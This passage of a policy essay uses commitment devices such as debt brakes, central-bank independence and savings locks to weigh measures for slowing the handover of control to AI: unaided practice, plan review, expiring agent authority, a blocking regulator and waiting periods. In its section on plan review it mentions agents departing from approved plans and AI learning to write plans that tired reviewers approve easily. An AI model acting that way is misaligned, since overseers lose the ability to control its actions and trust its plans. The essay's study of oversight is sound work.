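The argument so far treats a government as one person who makes a plan and fears breaking it later. The philosopher Jon Elster popularised that comparison through the story of Ulysses and the mast, but came to doubt it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He argued that a constitution is often a way for the current majority to bind others, such as its opponents or the next generation. And if a whole society did want to bind itself, there would be nobody outside it to enforce the commitment.

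The history of the debt brake fits his doubt well. In 2009, parliament imposed a limit that would apply in full only after two more federal elections and was stricter for the states than for the federal government. The Christian Democrats used the rule in court against a government they opposed, then loosened it when they were about to govern. The outgoing parliament passed that change in its last days to bypass the members voters had just elected.

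One reply to Elster is that people who can't be sure of staying in power have a reason to accept limits that apply to everyone. A party that expects to be in opposition half the time may give up some freedom in office to stop its rivals from running up debts that it will inherit. This is a bargain between competitors, like a ban that two rival firms would both sign. It lasts only while each side fears the other's turn in office, and it does nothing for people who are too young to vote or not yet born, who will repay much of the money.

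The case for central banks depends less on whom the law restrains. In Kydland and Prescott's example, everybody is worse off when the government can't keep its promise, so a law that restrains the next government also helps the people living under that government. But borrowers gain from low real interest rates and savers lose, and a president who appoints a governor for 14 years is choosing who will overrule his successors.

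### Why one gave way and the other has held so far

Germany loosened its debt brake after 16 years, even though doing so required a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. The Federal Reserve's independence was legally easier to undo, because Congress could end the governors' protection from dismissal with an ordinary law. Even so, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in an election season against the president's wishes.

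Central banks and debt limits differ partly in how pressure builds on them. A central bank reconsiders its decision every few weeks, so it can ease policy a little when the economy weakens and tighten it again later. Germany's debt brake allowed little adjustment of that kind outside an emergency. Postponed repairs piled up from year to year, and every party saw more and more that it wanted to fund. When Germany finally loosened the limit, it did so by hundreds of billions of euros at once.

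Central banks and debt limits also had different defenders. A central bank has officials with long terms and reputations to lose, who can refuse to do what a president wants. Trump would have to replace them one at a time, and his own appointee turned out to be no help to him. A debt limit has no staff to defend it, so it depends on courts and political parties. The German court could stop a government from evading the limit, but it had no role when the parties that had protected the rule wanted the money and two thirds of parliament agreed to change the text.

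Political interference with a central bank can also be punished faster than loosening a debt limit. If investors think a central bank has given in, borrowing costs can rise within hours, while the politicians who forced it are still in office. Germany began with much less debt than most large rich countries, so investors were willing to lend it more, and the people who will repay the loans had no way to object. The Federal Reserve's position is not secure either, because it rests on a single vote in the Supreme Court, and the committee that Trump appointed has not yet given its verdict on Cook.

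## Which commitments could slow the handover to AI

Locked savings accounts, automatic pensions and independent central banks were designed for other purposes. How useful they are as models for slowing the handover to AI depends on why people hand over control, and the causes seem to differ across the five cases of handover.

| Who hands over | What they gain now | What may be lost later | Signs of present bias | Strongest rival explanation |
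|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess students who ask for the move | Less effort | About half of their improvement | They seem to have known it hurt their learning, and many later preferred training without tips | Not knowing how large the loss was |
| Programmers who let agents act unapproved | Fewer interruptions | Understanding of their own code | Few, though some knew they were learning less | Justified trust, and prompts that were hard to judge |
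| Firms that hire fewer beginners | Lower wage costs | Experienced staff who can check AI systems | Managers cut long-term spending to meet quarterly targets | Rivals can hire away trained staff |
| Anthropic, dropping its promise to pause | Keeping up with rivals | A limit on releasing dangerous models | It put off defining the hardest safety level | Competition |
| Legislators who postpone AI rules | Lower costs for companies | Human oversight of high-risk systems | They acted just before the rules began, after slow preparation | Technical standards were not ready |

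Present bias is most convincing as an explanation for the chess students' behavior, because they felt the effort at once and would bear the loss themselves. In the other cases, society has more at stake, and much of the loss falls on somebody else, such as a manager's successors or a wrongly rejected job applicant. People may want to limit their own choices when they will bear the loss themselves, but they have little reason to when they can pass it on. Voluntary commitment devices therefore suit students and perhaps programmers, while firms and legislatures need limits that somebody else enforces.

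### When commitments held

A commitment is easier to keep if everyone can see when someone breaks it. The smokers in the Philippines took a urine test, which gave a clear answer. Anthropic's thresholds did not, because its models passed the quick tests but this did not show that the danger was high. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. Without such figures, a law to keep people in charge of the economy would be very hard to enforce.

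It also helps if someone else enforces the commitment. The Green Bank kept the key to its savers' boxes, and a court stopped the German government from moving emergency borrowing into a climate fund. By contrast, Anthropic's board could release the company from its promise whenever it chose.

A commitment should be slow or difficult to abandon, but how slow depends on how long the temptation lasts. A one-day delay in changing a phone's screen-time limit is long enough to outlast a wish to keep scrolling. Germany loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing after 16 years, even though this required a two-thirds majority, because the pressure to spend had built up throughout that time.

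A smoker can quit even if other smokers don't, but if only one company stops handing control to AI, it may just lose its lead. Commitments meant to counter competitive pressure therefore have to cover rivals too.

Finally, the rule has to adapt without losing its force. Germany's debt brake adapted too little, while central banks avoided that problem. Anthropic's escape clause expanded until every commitment was conditional.

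These conditions come from comparing a small number of cases, and nobody has tested them separately. Meeting them doesn't guarantee success, since two thirds of the smokers who signed a contract failed the test. Automatic pension enrolment meets few of the conditions and still raised participation sharply, so a measure can also work by making the safer choice the default. Most of the evidence for the six measures below comes from other fields, and applying it to AI is an inference.

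### Regular practice without AI

People who supervise AI agents stop doing the work themselves, and so lose the skill they need to judge the agents' work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises this as "oversight degrades the overseer" and proposes that staff regularly do the task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work.

A fixed schedule for practising without AI would help employees who mean to practise but keep putting it off, and it would keep managers from cancelling training in busy weeks. It would also help people who do not realise how much they have forgotten, because they would find out during an hour of unaided work.

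How much practice they need depends on how fast the skill fades. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who always hands over a fixed share p of their tasks ends up with a skill of

$$\theta^* = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

where Δ sets how fast skill fades when the AI system does the work. If Δ is 2, a person who does a tenth of the tasks unaided ends up with a skill of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Δ is 0.1, the same practice preserves a skill of 0.53. A monthly session might therefore be plenty for one job and nearly useless for another. Employers could find out by testing staff without AI every few months.

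The best precedent is airline pilots' compulsory simulator checks, which have lasted in a competitive industry. The checks concentrate on emergencies, so practising the hardest cases may preserve more useful skill than the model implies. Similar checks may also work for lawyers or benefit officers, but this is an inference from the pilots' case.

The most likely failure is a token test that everybody passes, so someone outside the team should set it. Giving up half a day a week for practice also costs a firm money that its rivals don't spend, so it might drop a voluntary scheme after a bad quarter.

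### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions. Asking programmers and others who supervise agents to review plans would change their behaviour, but it would mainly address fatigue and uninformative prompts, which explain careless approval better than present bias does.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the underlying problem "oversight saturation". Agents work faster than people can review, and people who get repeated requests start approving them by reflex. This can go unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong. Reviewing plans reduces the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest related changes, such as letting an agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews all of it at once, and having software do the checks that need no judgement.

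But an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Software would therefore have to compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and stop the agent when they differ.

People could also start approving plans as carelessly as they once approved commands. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that nobody review work they benefit from. Organisations could also plant known errors and see who catches them. Even five would be informative, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss all five only about 3 per cent of the time, while one who catches 14 per cent, like Anthropic's testers, would miss all five almost half the time.

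Planted errors have the same drawbacks as other ways of monitoring reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to pass the test without reviewing any better. They also warn that a developer who trains an AI system on approvals from tired reviewers could teach it to write plans that are easy to approve. This is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

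People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues object that a search engine only finds documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. Their objection is only partly convincing. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have adapted by interrupting more often, although learning when to interrupt doesn't restore lost skills.

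The evidence for this measure is more direct than for the others, because the rejection figures come from people using an AI agent. But the figures don't show that users rejected the right plans. Planting errors in some plans would also help test that.

### Authority that expires

An organisation could give an AI system authority over a task for a limited time, after which the task returns to people unless somebody renews the arrangement. This would change the behaviour of managers and officials who intend to reconsider a handover but never get round to it.

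In the earlier example, a naive person's skills fade while they put off taking a task back. The burden of acting at once is 10, but the burden of waiting a week seems to be only 9.27. If the AI system's authority is about to expire and renewing it takes effort worth 1, such as writing a justification, the burden of waiting seems to be 10.27, and the person takes the task back.

In this example, the first expiry date has to come within about 13 weeks to make a difference. After a year, the burden of taking the task back would be 20.4, while the burden of waiting would seem to be 19.63, even including the effort of renewal, so the person would renew.

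*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a way to end an AI agent's authority without its cooperation. Revoking the agent's legal authority would also cancel the credentials of any other agents to which it had passed work. Companies covered by the system would refuse to deal with an agent that had no valid credential. Somebody would still have to revoke the authority, but automatic expiry would remove that requirement.

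Expiry could also help keep a loss of control from becoming permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence, so dependence on AI or temporary delegation alone is not enough. A renewal date gives people a regular chance to take back control, but only if they can still do the work they delegated. If a hospital has nobody left who can plan its operating lists, it will renew the AI system's authority every time.

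Renewal could become a formality for other reasons, especially if the AI system writes the justification. The US Congress put an expiry date on Section 702, a major foreign surveillance law, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The evidence on whether expiry dates would work for AI is therefore mixed, and most of it comes from pensions, where the default option has a strong effect at first that weakens over time.

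### A higher threshold for postponing AI rules

Legislators could require a larger majority to postpone a rule on AI than to pass one. This would make them less likely to postpone a rule just as its costs arrive, whether because of present bias, lobbying or bargaining between patient and impatient members. Sahoo similarly proposes requiring a supermajority to change the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, though the evidence for this proposal is a simulation.

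If the European Parliament had a threshold like Germany's, which requires two thirds of all members, postponing the rules on high-risk AI would have required 480 of its 720 votes. The postponement received 423. It might still have passed under the higher threshold, because some of the 174 members who abstained might have supported it if their votes had mattered. But if it had failed, companies would have had to follow rules whose technical standards were unfinished.

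The threshold should therefore allow for good reasons to wait. For example, the law could extend a deadline automatically if an independent body confirmed that the standards were late, and require a two-thirds vote for any other delay. That body should not be responsible for the standards being late.

Legislators could get around the threshold by keeping the date and narrowing the list of high-risk uses. They could also trade votes. In the earlier example of a legislature with one patient and one impatient member, the impatient member gains 3.25 from breaking the plan and the patient member loses 2.15. Even if both had to agree, the impatient member could win the patient member's consent with a favour worth between 2.15 and 3.25.

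Germany's experience shows that a high threshold can last for years, but that threshold concerned debt, and the government kept looking for ways around it. In the European Union, the treaties set the institutions' voting rules. Changing those rules would require every member state to agree, which would probably take longer than the delay the change was meant to prevent.

### A body that can hold back a model

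An independent body that could stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model would counter AI companies' present bias and, at least among domestic rivals, competitive pressure.

Amodei supports such a power, and had already called in June for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI has proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan is a sequence, though it reads like a list of duties, and that its most important requirements depend on steps it doesn't spell out. A government can't sensibly block a model based on an evaluation that nobody yet knows how to do.

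In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects some of the body's judgements to be disputed whatever procedure it follows, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. That is a reasonable answer to the uncertainty if companies can challenge decisions quickly and the body must publish its reasons.

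The main precedent is the independent central bank, and the comparison is only partly encouraging. Investors can punish political interference with a central bank, but if a president forced an AI regulator to approve a model, the developer's share price might rise. An American AI regulator would probably also lack the Federal Reserve's legal protection, so its independence would depend on political support.

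Blocking a model is also far more drastic than a small change in interest rates. A regulator that could only approve or forbid models would face great pressure over every decision. It would be easier to defend a regulator that could also require more tests, limit who uses a model or lengthen a waiting period. This too is an inference from central banking.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to control companies makes people more dependent on the state, which may need them less as AI does more of its work. A regulator should therefore answer to courts and an elected legislature as well as to the government of the day.

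### A waiting period between models

Requiring every company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one addresses competition most directly. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the race between companies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

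The rule might also help with present bias. Executives would not have to decide to stop each time a tempting new model was ready, because the wait would begin automatically.

annawang (2026) proposes one detailed design in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The fingerprint would establish when the wait began, though the auditor would presumably need the company's records to check that nobody used the model early. The wait would initially be 10 days and could rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. This escape clause is much stronger than Anthropic's old one because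 the company doesn't decide when it applies.

A waiting period would cause only a modest delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

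In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring companies to let the public use a model for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Outsiders might then find problems that the company had missed. But the rule would give a company with a dangerous model a reason to release it, so it would work best alongside a body that could block the release.

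Foreign companies could ignore an American rule. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project accepts that starting with domestic regulation may still be good. A short wait at home would at least show whether auditors can detect violations, as they would need to under any international agreement.

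### Why self-control is not enough

A firm that responds to competition can be worse off if it restricts itself. In the earlier example, two patient firms each lose 2 when both hand a task to AI. If one has made a binding promise not to, it loses 5 because its rival takes its customers. Better self-control, longer-term bonuses or a locked setting would not change this.

A ban on both firms would leave each with 0, but either could gain 3 by breaking it while the other obeyed. To deter this, the penalty has to be more than 3. If the firms are also present-biased, with a β of 0.75, and the extra customers arrive at once, the later loss of 12 feels like 9, so breaking the ban seems to bring a gain of 6 instead of 3. An immediate penalty would then have to be more than 6. If the courts took years to impose it, the firms would discount the penalty too, and it would have to be more than 8.

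Competition and present bias therefore call for the same kind of rule, but present bias makes quick, heavy penalties more important. The rule is also easier to agree on early, because executives with present bias accept a limit more readily while it is still far away, and they have less reason to refuse if their rivals make the same promise. The difficulty is making sure that nobody postpones the limit when it is due to take effect.

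Remedies for present bias can do more on their own where there is little competition. A benefits office, for example, could schedule time for staff to practice without AI, or let an AI system's authority expire, without losing claimants to a rival. It would still have to pay for the extra staff time.

### The case against binding rules

A commitment can preserve a mistake, because rules written for today's AI systems may soon be useless or harmful. In Anthropic's study, for example, an automatic check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did, so replacing that check with a legal requirement that a person approve every command would have made people less safe. A rule should therefore specify what people must remain able to do, such as understand, reject and reverse an important decision, and leave the method open. It should also set a review date, when somebody other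 than the regulated companies decides whether it still works.

Binding rules can also prevent large benefits. In the earlier example of 100 possible handovers, banning all of them would save a person with a β of 0.7 from losing 27 but give up a gain of 300. This comparison changes if the handovers add up to a loss that nobody can reverse, so the strongest case is for rules that preserve people's ability to take back control. Regular practice and time limits on AI's authority do this while still letting AI do most of the work.

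Kulveit and colleagues accept that limiting AI will often mean giving up something valuable, and that the more people have to give up, the harder they will try to evade the limits. They expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps" until someone finds a way to keep whole institutions working for people who are no longer needed to run them. They also want to strengthen human influence more directly, for example with AI systems that faithfully represent people's interests. But they admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. That is a good reason not to expect too much from these six measures, though a stopgap is still useful if it preserves the means to change course.

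Rules may also favour established companies, as critics of Amodei's plan suspect. This objection applies less to the waiting period than to most rules, and annawang's version exempts models below a minimum level of capability. Regular practice would burden a small law firm more than a large one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI to subsidise human participation in important sectors, and some of that money could pay for small firms to keep their staff in practice.
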